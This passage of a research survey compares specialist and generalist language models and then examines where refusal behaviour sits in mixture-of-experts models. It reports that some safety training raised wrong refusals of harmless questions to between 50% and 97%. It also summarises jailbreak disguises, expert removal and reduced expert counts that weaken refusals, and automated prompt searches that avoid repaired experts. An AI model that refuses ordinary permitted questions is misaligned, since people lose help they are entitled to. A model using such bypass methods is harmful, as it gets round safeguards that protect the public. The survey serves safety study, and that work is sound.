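$$D_{\text{total}} = D_{\text{shared}} + K\,D_{\text{domain}}.$$

In their largest run with the 1.3-billion-parameter models, Seto and colleagues spent 340 billion of 720 billion training tokens on a shared phase of general text, then trained each of the 16 specialists on about 24 billion tokens from its own domain. General text therefore made up 93% of each specialist's training data.

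Models that seem to learn a field by themselves may also depend on their pretraining. *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on medical multiple-choice questions alone, and step-by-step reasoning appeared without any examples of it. On questions unlike those in training, the model scored 8 points higher than one fine-tuned on answers. But the experiment began with a pretrained model of 3 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that medical text alone would have been enough.

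Developers can also add a domain's text during pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mixed small collections on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs into general pretraining data and repeated them 10 to 50 times. After fine-tuning, these models performed better in their domain and had forgotten less than models trained on the domain's text only during fine-tuning. In an economic sense this is still adaptation, because most of the training text remained general.

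In distillation, the transfer between domains comes from a teacher model. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that distillation is more common than the alternatives for fine-tuning medical models to reason, with general models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as teachers. The student trains on worked reasoning from a teacher that learned from many fields, but it doesn't automatically gain the teacher's breadth. The imitation run by Huan and colleagues distilled a 32-billion-parameter model and taught the student mathematics at the expense of much else. Fine-tuning on mathematics alone similarly damaged the general ability of BAR's mathematics expert.

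Adapted and distilled specialists can be cheap to make because someone else has paid for the generalist. A hospital that adapts an open model pays only for its own domain. If nobody trained generalists any more, hospitals would have to keep using old ones or share the cost of a new one. The generalist does not always have to be large, since the shared model in the experiment by Seto and colleagues had only 1.3 billion parameters. Distillation is more demanding because the teacher needs to be better than the student at the task.

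### Whether small models have room for breadth

An objection to all this is that a small model can't hold everything. If its parameters are full, each fact about music displaces one about medicine, and a narrow model will know its own field better. Seto and colleagues tested this in a setting where the only thing to learn was facts. They gave a transformer with 12.9 million parameters two phonebooks, each with 80,000 random names and 22-digit numbers. The digits in two phonebooks with no entries in common contain

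$$2 \times 80{,}000 \times 22 \times \log_2 10 \approx 11.7 \text{ million bits},$$

or nearly one bit per parameter.

A single model could not accurately memorise two different phonebooks. When training was limited, the best result came from training one model on both phonebooks for 20% to 40% of the time, then splitting it into two models, one for each phonebook. The shared phase may have taught both models the format. Splitting never helped when the two phonebooks were identical. With twice as much training, models that split early memorised everything, but training on both phonebooks for too long still lowered accuracy, so too little training does not fully explain the errors.

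The objection therefore holds for facts, at least when a model is small compared with what it has to memorise. Random telephone numbers support it most strongly, because knowing one doesn't help a model remember another. Medicine and chemistry, however, share facts as well as methods. Seto and colleagues also found that larger models need more shared training before splitting becomes worthwhile, as we would expect if limited capacity were part of the reason to split.

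*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which specialised models did better at every size for the same computation, and the advantage grew with size. The researchers had expected larger models to benefit less. Limited capacity can't easily explain this result, since larger models have more capacity. A specialist may simply gain from spending more of its training on relevant text. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, a specialised model with 1 billion parameters, which had also trained on general text, outperformed an ordinary model with 3 billion in domains far from typical web text, because the larger model lacked exposure to those domains rather than capacity.

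The argument that breadth reduces depth is weaker still for skills. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a 4-billion-parameter model learned five domains together about as well as five copies learned them separately. If a single model runs out of room for facts, training separate models is one remedy. On text from five specialised fields, the 16 specialists of Seto and colleagues had an average perplexity 9% lower than that of a single 1.3-billion-parameter model, but together they also store 16 times as many parameters. A mixture-of-experts model can also add that much storage, with little extra computation per token, while still learning from all the domains at once.

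## Whether several small specialists can replace one generalist

Developers may need a generalist to train good specialists, but they do not have to keep running it afterwards. A company could adapt one general model into several small ones, put a dispatcher in front of them and switch the large model off. People who say that specialists can "replace" a generalist are often making a weaker claim than this.

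### What replacement requires

A family of specialists replaces a generalist if it answers the same requests at least as well on average, and costs no more in total. Let $R$ be the set of requests that users send, $Q(r)$ the quality of the answer to request $r$, and $C$ the total cost. Then both of these must hold:

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} Q_{\text{family}}(r) \ge \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} Q_{\text{general}}(r), \qquad C_{\text{family}} \le C_{\text{general}}.$$

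$R$ has to include requests that span domains, such as the question about liability for a faulty medical device, and requests that fit no specialist. $C$ has to include the dispatcher, idle servers, and readapting every specialist when a better general model appears. An average can hide a serious failure, so a buyer might add a minimum score for requests where mistakes are dangerous.

Two weaker claims are easier to support. One is that a specialist beats a generalist within the specialist's domain. The other is that specialists can do most of the work while a generalist handles the rest. Splitting the work this way may save a lot of money, but it still requires running a generalist.

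### The economic case

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, argues for using small models in agents, which are programs that complete a task by calling a language model and other software many times. Most of these calls are for narrow, repetitive jobs, such as extracting a date from a form. The paper argues that a model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters can do one such job well enough if it is fine-tuned for it. It can also be trained to produce only the format that the surrounding software accepts.

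A company would make the change gradually. It would record its agent's calls to a large model, remove private data, group the calls by type and fine-tune a small model for each group. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough.

According to the paper, serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a thirtieth and a tenth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. The saving is smaller if the generalist is a mixture of experts. For each token, Qwen3-235B-A22B uses about three times as many parameters as a dense 7-billion-parameter model, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses fewer than half as many. Compared with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the dense specialist saves memory but not computation.

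Underused servers can also cancel the saving, as the NVIDIA paper acknowledges. Suppose a generalist's server costs $10 an hour and a specialist's costs $1, and each can handle 1,000 requests an hour. A request costs about 1.7 cents on the generalist's server if it is 60% busy, but 2 cents on the specialist's if it is only 5% busy because few people ask about its subject. The paper says the outcome depends on the case, though it predicts that better scheduling software will favour small models.

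Specialists can also be built as adapters on one shared general model. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026), an article republished by O'Reilly, describes LoRA, which leaves a model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, the adapter. A server can keep the shared model loaded and add a different adapter for each domain. The saving depends on how small the shared model can be.

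### Small models that win at one job

*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that a small model can beat a far larger one at a narrow job, in this case picking the right software tools from a large collection to handle a request. A model splits the request into steps, a search program finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward tool choices that matched the answer key and plans that led the search program to the right tools.

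The trained 8-billion-parameter model picked exactly the right set of tools from a collection of 1,419 for 41.5% of the 2,124 test requests. A trained model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 37.6%. Llama 4 Maverick, a general model with 402 billion parameters, reached 30.6% with the best of four prompting methods.

Maverick is a weak baseline, however. Meta released it in April 2025, and the researchers prompted it but did not train it for the task. In the workflow designed for the small models it scored only 10.1%, half the score of the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so that workflow evidently suited it badly. The scoring also counts one extra tool as a complete failure, and the trained models had seen thousands of examples of the expected answers. Maverick wrote the worked examples for the small models, so here too the specialist learned from a generalist.

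The skill carried over to other collections. On two sets of requests that each need a single tool, the trained model scored 29.9% and 69.0%, while Maverick's best scores were 16.0% and 47.9%. Moore (2026), in *Small AI Models Can Outperform Much Larger Models*, points out that the experiments did not measure the cost of running the models or whether the chosen tools completed the user's task. The study therefore supports the claim about quality within one job, but not the claim about cost.

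Chess is a popular example of the same idea, but it is weaker evidence. Rosenblat notes that general chatbots often make illegal moves, while Stockfish, a chess program that runs on an ordinary computer, beats the best human players. But Stockfish searches through possible moves and is not a language model. Rosenblat also trained a 15-million-parameter language model on chess, and it predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. He did not compare it with a generalist, and predicting a person's move is a different skill from playing well.

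Advocates of small models generally still want to keep a generalist. NVIDIA's researchers recommend small models by default and large ones "selectively and sparingly", for open-ended conversation and general reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, keeps large models for long documents, reasoning that combines many facts and judgements that affect safety. Rosenblat recommends general models for companies that are still defining their problem.

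### Drexler's services

The idea of dividing AI into many limited systems is older than today's language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that researchers usually pictured very advanced AI as a single rational agent, an abstraction borrowed from idealised models of human decision-making. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that together do the work expected of a general intelligence. According to Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, each service carries out a specific task and delivers bounded results using bounded resources and time. A service may be far better than any human at its task.

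Drexler's limits apply to the task, not to the size or breadth of the model, so a very large generalist that translates one document and then stops also provides a bounded service. His proposal allows a family of small specialists but does not require one. A single general model that software uses for thousands of separate jobs fits it about as well.

Critics reply that people will prefer general agents. Services might do everything the productive economy needs, but someone has to choose and combine them. A person who simply wants more money would rather tell an agent to earn some and let it work out how. This is a prediction about what people will buy, and it doesn't show that services would do the work worse. If it is right, more of the requests in $R$ will be open-ended and span several domains, which makes it harder to replace a generalist with specialists.

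### Microsoft's cybersecurity model

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which Microsoft released in July 2026, is a commercial test of specialisation. It looks for security flaws in software and works inside MDASH, a Microsoft system that coordinates more than 100 agents running on several models. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, claims that it beats Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points at half the cost on CyberGym, a set of about 1,500 tasks based on flaws in real software (Kobsik, 2026, *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier*).

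The score is for MDASH as a whole, which also uses GPT-5.4, a general reasoning model from OpenAI. Suleyman and Gallot write in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (2026) that the specialist handles up to 90% of tasks and that GPT-5.4 takes the 10% that are exceptionally hard. In Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026), David Weston, another Microsoft executive, puts the specialist's share of the work at roughly 95%.

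The size of the lead depends on how one counts successes. In August, Microsoft added a clarification with three scores for the same system:

| What counts as a success | MDASH score |
|---|---|
| An input that crashes the program through any flaw | 96% |
| At least one of several inputs triggers a known flaw in the test set | 90.4% |
| The single input that the agent submits triggers a known flaw in the test set | 86.3% |

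Microsoft used the first score for its headline, while the CyberGym leaderboard shows the third. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, reports that Mythos scored 83.1% in April. The leaderboard score is about 3 points higher. Even this comparison is uncertain, because CyberGym introduced the strictest way of counting only in July. The post also warns that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark. In the version that most companies report, the agent receives a description of a known flaw, so it does not have to discover anything new.

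The "half the cost" figure compares MDASH with its own earlier version, which ran on GPT-5.4, a smaller variant of that model and an OpenAI coding model, not with the cost of running Mythos. The work that stays with the generalist also limits how much specialists can save. If the generalist kept the hardest tenth of the tasks, and those cost four times as much as the average task, they would make up 40% of the original bill, so even a free specialist could save no more than 60%.

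The comparison with the earlier version of MDASH is more informative. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that replacing 80% of the models in MDASH with the specialist raised its CyberGym score from 88.4% to 95.95%. If nothing else changed, the specialist improved quality as well as cost, which is good evidence for a division of labour in one field. The result also suggests that part of the lead over Mythos came from MDASH itself, since the system had already scored above Mythos's 83.1% without the specialist.

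The model is also a mixture of experts with 5 billion active parameters but 137 billion in total, too many for an ordinary consumer device, so it is not small in the sense that NVIDIA's researchers use. Microsoft made it by fine-tuning its coding model. The model card gives no CyberGym score for the specialist alone. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can write working attacks, the specialist alone scored zero in all three categories, but Microsoft had trained it to refuse offensive tasks, so the zeros might reflect refusals rather than inability. Microsoft also rules out any use of the model outside MDASH. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) says that no single model is best for every security task, which supports using several models together but not doing without the general one.

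### Medical models against general ones

Medicine offers many direct comparisons between specialist and general models. Comparing a medical model with the general model it was adapted from shows whether the adaptation helped. To find out whether a hospital would lose quality by choosing the specialist, researchers need to compare it with the best general models available.

Adaptation often helps a little. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* found that two medical models, MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B, scored about 17% and 20% higher in relative terms than the models they came from. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) found less benefit on questions about scientific articles, where only one pair of models differed significantly. *MMBU* (2026) compared six pairs on biomedical images and found that results varied by field. One medical model, Lingshu-32B, did worse than its general counterpart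 in most fields.

*MedMeta* (2026) suggests why the benefit varies. It compared conclusions to medical reviews written by MedGemma and the general model Gemma. When the models worked from memory, language-model judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher. When the models were given the underlying studies, neither human experts nor the language-model judges found a significant difference. Medical training seems to have helped mainly with recalling facts, which a search system can supply to any model. *CareMedEval* also gave its models the full article, which may be why it found so little difference.

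Medical models mostly do worse than current generalists. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that general ones consistently did better, though the medical ones did well for their size. That matters to a hospital with little money for hardware, because the top-ranked general models are likely to be much larger. But size does not fully explain the difference. In the tests by *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Qwen3-8B had the highest average, and it is a general model no larger than the medical model BioMed-R1-8B. A newer generalist can overtake a specialist adapted from an older one, and the hospital then has to pay for the adaptation again.

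*HIVMedQA* (2025), which tested models on questions about HIV care, found that medically tuned models other than MedGemma did no better than general ones. The paper suggests that concentrating on medical text makes a model lose some of the broad language ability it needs for ambiguous cases. It did not test this explanation, but the explanation fits the forgetting that others have measured after narrow fine-tuning.

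Doctors' ratings of finished products, by contrast, favour a specialised tool. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts judged answers to questions that arose during patient care, and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, came first. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an earlier paper that found general models ahead of such tools on medical benchmarks, and a reply that the benchmarks were too limited to support that conclusion. Different systems may do better on examination questions than on doctors' real questions. A clinical tool can also search the medical literature before answering. Its success could therefore come from the search rather than the model, as the *MedMeta* results would suggest, and a hospital could give a generalist the same search.

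### What a dispatcher has to achieve

These comparisons give each request to a model chosen in advance. A family of specialists needs a dispatcher to make that choice, and an invented example shows how good it has to be. Suppose each specialist answers 90% of requests correctly in its own domain and 50% outside it, while a generalist answers 85% in every domain. If the dispatcher picks the right specialist with probability $p$, the family does at least as well when

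$$0.90\,p + 0.50\,(1-p) \ge 0.85, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \ge \frac{0.85-0.50}{0.90-0.50} = 0.875.$$

The dispatcher must therefore be right at least 87.5% of the time. This threshold rises as general models improve. If a new generalist answers 88% of requests correctly, the dispatcher must be right 95% of the time. Requests that fit no specialist have the same effect as dispatcher mistakes. If they make up one request in eight, and the specialists answer half of them correctly, the system only matches the original generalist even with a perfect dispatcher.

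With a dispatcher that is right 95% of the time, the family answers 88% of single requests correctly. Suppose now that a task has five steps, that one wrong step ruins it, and that errors at different steps are independent. The specialists complete $0.88^5$, or 53%, of such tasks, and the generalist $0.85^5$, or 44%. But if each step goes to a different specialist, the work changes hands four times. A 5% chance of losing something essential at each handover reduces the specialists' result to

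$$0.88^5 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.43,$$

slightly below the generalist's. The two are equal when the loss per handover is about 4.2%.

| Arrangement | Five-step tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Generalist | 44% |
| Specialists, dispatched at each step, nothing lost between them | 53% |
| The same, with a 5% loss at each of four handovers | 43% |
| One specialist, chosen once for a task within a single domain | 56% |

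The last row assumes that the dispatcher chooses once, again with 95% accuracy, and that the chosen model does all five steps. It shows that specialists are most attractive for long work that stays within one subject. The example slightly favours the generalist because it assumes that a single model never loses track of its earlier steps.

### How the arrangement fails

A dispatcher has to choose a specialist for a request before any model has worked on it. Someone who writes "my back hurts when I lift boxes, and my manager won't change my shifts" might want medical advice, legal advice about employment, or both. There is little direct evidence on how often dispatchers choose correctly, but in the FlexOlmo experiments, a dispatcher in front of separate models did clearly worse than a single model with combined experts.

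Tool selection is a related problem. If a request needs three tools and errors are independent, a system that chooses all three correctly 41.5% of the time chooses each one correctly about 75% of the time. That is below the 87.5% in the example, though picking one tool from more than a thousand is much harder than picking one specialist from a dozen.

Requests that span several subjects cause difficulties even when every specialist is good, because dividing the work sensibly requires some knowledge of all the subjects involved. Zhou, Magesh and colleagues ran into this problem on TaskBench, a collection of tasks from unfamiliar domains that each need several tools. Their trained model scored 72.8%. Maverick scored 80.6% when it worked through each request as a whole, but at most 60.2% when it had to plan the steps in advance. The researchers conclude that planning needs some knowledge of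 the domain. A dispatcher that divides mixed requests well would therefore need some of the broad knowledge that using specialists was supposed to make unnecessary.

Context is lost when a model receives only part of the information the previous model had. In the same workflow, the model that picks a tool receives the current step and the candidate tools, but not the original request or the other steps. This keeps each call short, and it works if no step depends on the result of another, as the researchers assume. In many tasks, however, steps do depend on each other. In the case of the faulty medical device, a medical specialist might conclude that the device probably caused the injury, but that an earlier illness could also explain it. If the legal specialist receives only "the device caused the injury", its advice will be wrong even though both models did their own part well. Passing on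 the full record avoids this, but then every specialist has to interpret material from outside its domain.

The remaining failure is a specialist that answers requests outside its domain. A dispatcher's mistake does less harm if the specialist that receives the request can detect it. Suppose the specialists in the example detect half of the requests that reach them by mistake and pass these to the generalist. Their average on misdirected requests rises from 50% to 67.5%, and the dispatcher then needs to be right only 78% of the time. But narrow training may give a model few examples of questions it should decline, and a model that declines too readily passes on work it could have handled itself. MDASH makes a similar judgement when it decides that a task is too hard for its specialist, but Suleyman and Gallot do not explain how. Passing requests on also requires keeping a more capable model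 running.

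## Where safety behaviour sits in a mixture-of-experts model

A specialist model may answer a harmless question from outside its field poorly, but its developer wants it to decline a harmful one. General models learn to decline harmful requests during post-training. Removing most of a model's experts may weaken this behaviour, depending on which parts of the full model the behaviour relied on.

### Four meanings of "where safety is"

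People who ask where safety sits in a model may have any of four places in mind.

1. *Where the model recognises harm.* Some part of the computation has to distinguish a request for help with poisoning someone from a question about which household chemicals are poisonous.
2. *Where the model produces the refusal.* Something must turn that recognition into an answer that declines.
3. *Where the model stores harmful knowledge.* A model that has never learned how to make a certain explosive can't explain it, whether or not it refuses, which is why some developers try to keep such knowledge in removable parts.
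4. *Which safeguards work outside the model.* A company can screen requests and answers with a separate model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, or limit who gets access.

Removing an expert could affect any of the first three and leave the others intact. The worst outcome is a model that still has the knowledge but no longer refuses. An outside filter keeps working whatever happens to the experts, but only while the company runs the model itself, because someone who downloads the model can leave the filter out.

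In *SAFEx*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate recognising harmful requests from refusing them. They sorted experts into a group that they think detects harmful content and another that they think controls the response. Simple classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless requests better using the first group's outputs than using those of randomly chosen experts nearby. The first group's outputs therefore contain information about whether a request is harmful, but this doesn't establish that the model uses that information to produce its answer.

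System prompts, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, fall between the second and fourth meanings. The text comes from outside the model but works only through the model's computation. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) gave three models 100 harmful requests. Mixtral answered 46 of them without a system prompt and 8 with a brief instruction to refuse. OLMoE answered 64 without a system prompt and 35 with the instruction. A developer who tests refusal with one system prompt therefore learns little about how the model behaves with another.

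### Why activity is not dependence

An expert can be active during refusals without being necessary for them, just as an expert can be used more for code than for other text without mattering much to the model's performance on code. The expert might trigger refusals, but it might instead process chemistry, if refused requests are about chemistry more often than other requests are. Or it might help produce polite apologies, in which case the model would still refuse without it, but more bluntly. Even if an expert does help trigger refusals, other experts may be able to perform the same function when it is removed.

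Counting how often the router picks each expert can also miss experts that matter to refusal. The router may pick an expert equally often for harmful and harmless text, but the expert can still affect refusal because its output differs between the two.

Marbut and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence. They counted how often each expert was the router's first choice on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, most experts showed little difference, while a few showed a large one, and earlier researchers had called such experts "safety experts". But the size of the difference poorly predicted how closely an expert's output was tied to refusal. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, ranged from −0.35 to 0.32 across models and system prompts. Experts with large differences were more closely tied to refusal than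 randomly chosen ones in gpt-oss-20b, but not in the other two models.

Counting only each token's first-choice expert also made refusal look more concentrated than it was. gpt-oss-20b uses four experts per token and gives the first only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, most of the apparent concentration disappeared. They also found signs that part of the refusal mechanism bypasses the experts, more so when the system prompt contained safety rules. They tentatively suggest that attention handles refusals that follow from instructions in the text, while the experts hold what the model learned in training.

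*RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that routing mostly follows the topic of a request, and that refusal can change while the routing stays nearly the same.

### Refusal without a few experts

Lai and colleagues tested four models without the experts in each model's response-control group, to measure directly how much refusal depends on them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this group contains 12 of the 6,144 experts. The model refused 93.6% of harmful requests with these experts and 71.6% without them, a drop of 22 percentage points, which the paper reports as 22%.

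| Model | Experts removed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Share of refusals that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 76% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 76% |
| Mixtral | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 72% |

About three-quarters of refusals survived in every model. The abstract's claim that safety mechanisms "heavily rely on a small subset" of experts is fair given how few experts were missing. But most of the model's safety behaviour remained without those 12 experts, so they do not contain all of it. The loss is still serious for someone running the model, because the share of harmful requests it did not refuse more than quadrupled, from 6.4% to 28.4%.

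Twelve experts are 0.2% of those the model stores, but they can make up a larger share of the experts used for a token. Each token uses only 384 experts across all layers, so the share would be about 3% if the router picked all 12.

The researchers also removed a different set of 15 experts from the same Qwen3 model, chosen with a less careful version of their selection method. Refusals fell by only 7 points, to 86.6%, so the loss depends on which experts are missing and not just on how many. But the paper doesn't report how removing 12 random experts affects refusals, or whether the model could still answer ordinary questions without the chosen ones. A model missing experts may fail to refuse because its output no longer makes sense, so the drop in refusals is an upper limit on the rise in usable harmful answers, at least for these requests.

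Comparing against random removals can overturn a conclusion about which components matter for safety. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on a model that handles images and text and is not a mixture of experts. The researchers identified 30 components as critical for safety in a version of the model pruned to half its parameters. This version refused 32.5% of the time without those components and 32.6% of the time without random ones. Without the random removals, the researchers could easily have taken the low refusal rate as proof that the 30 components mattered. However, the heavy pruning may have hidden a difference that the intact model would show.

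Lai and colleagues also argue that mixture-of-experts models are inherently more fragile than dense ones. When they disguised the harmful requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusals fell by 48.4 points with every expert in place, compared with 27.8 points for the dense Qwen3-32B. But the dense model uses almost ten times as many parameters for each token, so the difference may have little to do with experts.

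### Safety training that goes around the weak experts

Developers who find that a model answers disguised harmful requests usually train it further on examples of refusing them. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, argue that in a mixture-of-experts model this training can appear to succeed without correcting the experts that produced the harmful answers. The training loss falls whenever refusals become more probable, and training can make them more probable either by changing what those experts do or by changing the router so that harmful requests go to experts that already refuse.

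A simplified, invented example shows the difference. Suppose a layer has one expert that leads to refusal 95% of the time and another that does so 10% of the time, and the router sends a share $g$ of disguised requests to the first. The refusal rate is

$$R = 0.95\,g + 0.10\,(1-g).$$

With $g = 0.2$, the model refuses 27% of these requests. If training raises $g$ to 0.95 and changes nothing else, the model refuses 91%. Because the weak expert hasn't changed, a new disguise that lowers $g$ to 0.2 again returns the refusal rate to 27%. If training instead makes the weak expert refuse 95% of the time too, the model refuses 95% whatever the router does.

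Their method, RASA, is meant to rule out the first solution. The researchers pair a plain request that the model refuses with a disguised request that has the same harmful aim but gets an answer, and look for experts that are used more on the disguised version. Then they freeze the router and all other experts and train only these on a variety of refusals. With the router frozen, training can't lower the loss by sending requests to other experts, so it has to change the weak experts themselves. In a second stage, they freeze the experts and train the router to route a disguised request as it routes the plain one. This reduces the chance that a new disguise reaches an expert that the first stage missed. The two stages alternate for three rounds.

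Liang and colleagues call the weak experts "safety-critical", but Lai and colleagues use that label for experts that help a model refuse. A developer who removed every expert with that label, or protected every one, would be treating two opposite kinds of expert the same way.

### How well the repair works

After training on three kinds of disguise together, OLMoE gave harmless responses to 98% to 100% of test requests, up from between 10% and 47%. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 100% on all three kinds, up from between 4% and 9%. Mixtral scored at least 97%. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same or rose slightly.

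The main evidence that ordinary training takes the shortcut comes from a test on OLMoE. The researchers ran each retrained model on the request with the original model's routing.

| Kind of disguise | Original model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Nested stories | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
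| Persuasive wording | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

The figures are the share of responses that a language-model judge considered harmless. Under the old routing, ordinary training lost between half and three-quarters of its improvement over the original model, while RASA lost about a tenth or less. Ordinary training had therefore partly corrected the experts, but not enough to protect the model by itself.

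The test somewhat disadvantages ordinary training, which moved the routing five to nine times as far from the original as RASA did. Restoring the old routing therefore disturbs that model more, and part of the fall may come from the mismatch. Another experiment is less open to this objection because the models used their own routing. An automated search looked for prompts that would get a harmful answer while avoiding the repaired experts. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 60% after ordinary training and 12% after RASA. Both experiments favour the researchers' explanation, although the search used only one method on one model.

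The researchers also tested whether they had trained the right experts. Returning only the repaired experts to their original state cut the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts cut it to 92%. Putting the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%.

These experts far outnumber the 12 in Qwen3. RASA trains 10% to 15% of a model's experts at a time, and the selection changes during training. In OLMoE, it trained 234 to 265 of the 1,024 experts at some point, depending on the disguise. Between 86% and 96% of those were in the first four layers, which contain only 256 experts, so RASA must have trained roughly four-fifths or more of the experts there. If the random experts in the comparison came from all 16 layers, the results may partly reflect the importance of the early layers rather than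 of particular experts within them.

The repair also made the models refuse more harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Qwen3's rate of wrong refusals rose from 5% to 24%, and OLMoE's rose from 17% to 24%. Ordinary training produced rates of 50% to 97%, so its high safety scores were partly a result of refusing questions whether or not they were harmful.

Training on one disguise gave limited protection against others, especially in Qwen3. After training on persuasive wording alone, Qwen3 gave harmless responses to none of the scrambled requests and 6% of the nested stories, no real improvement on the original 4% for each. The disguises seem to share some weak experts, but not enough for training on one to protect well against the others. Long conversations also remain difficult. RASA reached only 20% on OLMoE against an automated opponent that adapts over several turns, and a version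 adapted to conversations reached 45% to 55%. Liang and colleagues did not test models larger than Mixtral, which has 47 billion parameters.

### Is concentrated safety good or bad?

Findings like these could mean that concentrated safety behaviour is easier to inspect and repair. If refusal depends on a few experts, a developer can monitor those, test them after every update and retrain them without disturbing the rest of the model. BAR deliberately concentrates safety behaviour this way, in a separate expert. But the findings could also mean that concentrated safety behaviour is easier to lose, because a developer who prunes or fine-tunes the wrong few experts loses most of it at once.

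Both conclusions assume that there is little redundancy, meaning that no other part of the model would produce the refusal if the known experts failed. Without that assumption, inspecting a few experts would miss the backups, and losing a few would do little harm. An invented calculation illustrates the exchange. Suppose a model refuses if at least one of $m$ groups of experts triggers a refusal, and each does so independently with probability $q$:

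$$R = 1 - (1-q)^m.$$

A model with one group and $q = 0.95$ refuses 95% of harmful requests, and so does a model with three groups and $q = 0.63$. If one group is removed from each, the first model refuses nothing, while the second still refuses 86%. Someone who tested the second model by removing one group at a time would see the refusal rate fall by only 9 percentage points each time, and might conclude that none of the groups is important.

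The results from Lai and colleagues lie between these extremes. In the models they tested, refusal was redundant enough for three-quarters of it to survive, but concentrated enough for a dozen experts to matter a good deal.

According to RASA, a harmful answer can come from any weak expert that a request reaches. Repair must therefore cover every route a request might take, and a strong backup expert doesn't help if the router doesn't use it. A developer could protect every expert that produces refusals today and still leave weak experts on other routes.

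The second conclusion is more pressing for people who plan to cut models into parts, because a model can lose its safety behaviour through a change made only to save money, even if nobody knows which experts are responsible for that behaviour. Repairing it requires finding the right experts, and the different methods of finding them do not agree well.

One solution is to put safety behaviour in the shared expert, which processes every request. Meng, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, strengthened safety behaviour there and left the router and the other experts unchanged. They report consistent gains on four models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, with little loss of other abilities. This concentrates safety in one sense, but any subset of experts would keep the shared expert. The method can't be used on models without a shared expert, such as Qwen3 and OLMoE.

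### Running a domain's experts alone

Using an expert subset is a severe test of these ideas, because a developer who keeps 32 of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B deletes 4,608 experts rather than 12. If the ranking ignores refusal and each expert is equally likely to be kept, 3 of those 12 would remain on average, and the chance of keeping them all would be about one in 17 million.

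The real outcome could be better or worse. Lai and colleagues found that the experts most active on harmless requests resembled those most active on plain harmful ones, so some experts that matter for refusal may rank highly in any domain. If refusal happens largely in the experts for a topic, a legal subset might still refuse to help forge a contract. It might refuse requests about chemical weapons less reliably, because the developer would have chosen its experts without any text on that subject. That would matter little if the subset had also lost its knowledge of chemistry, but it might keep some, since DeepSeek-R1's mathematics subset could still program.

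No published study seems to have measured refusal when a model runs only one domain's subset of experts. The subset experiments by Dong and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues measured task performance. The closest evidence is in *SafeStart*, where Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied a common way to make models faster. They kept every expert available but used only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the usual number of experts for each token. They then sent the models 472 harmful requests, along with an instruction not to refuse.

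| Model | Rescales the chosen experts' weights | Harmful answers, usual number of experts | Harmful answers, fewer experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | No | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| OLMoE | No | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | No | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | Yes | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Moonlight-16B | Yes | 86.9% | 81.6% |

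Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 2 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change without the instruction not to refuse. Counting only clearly harmful answers, human raters confirmed a rise of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE. Their smaller figure for DeepSeek-V2-Lite was not statistically significant.

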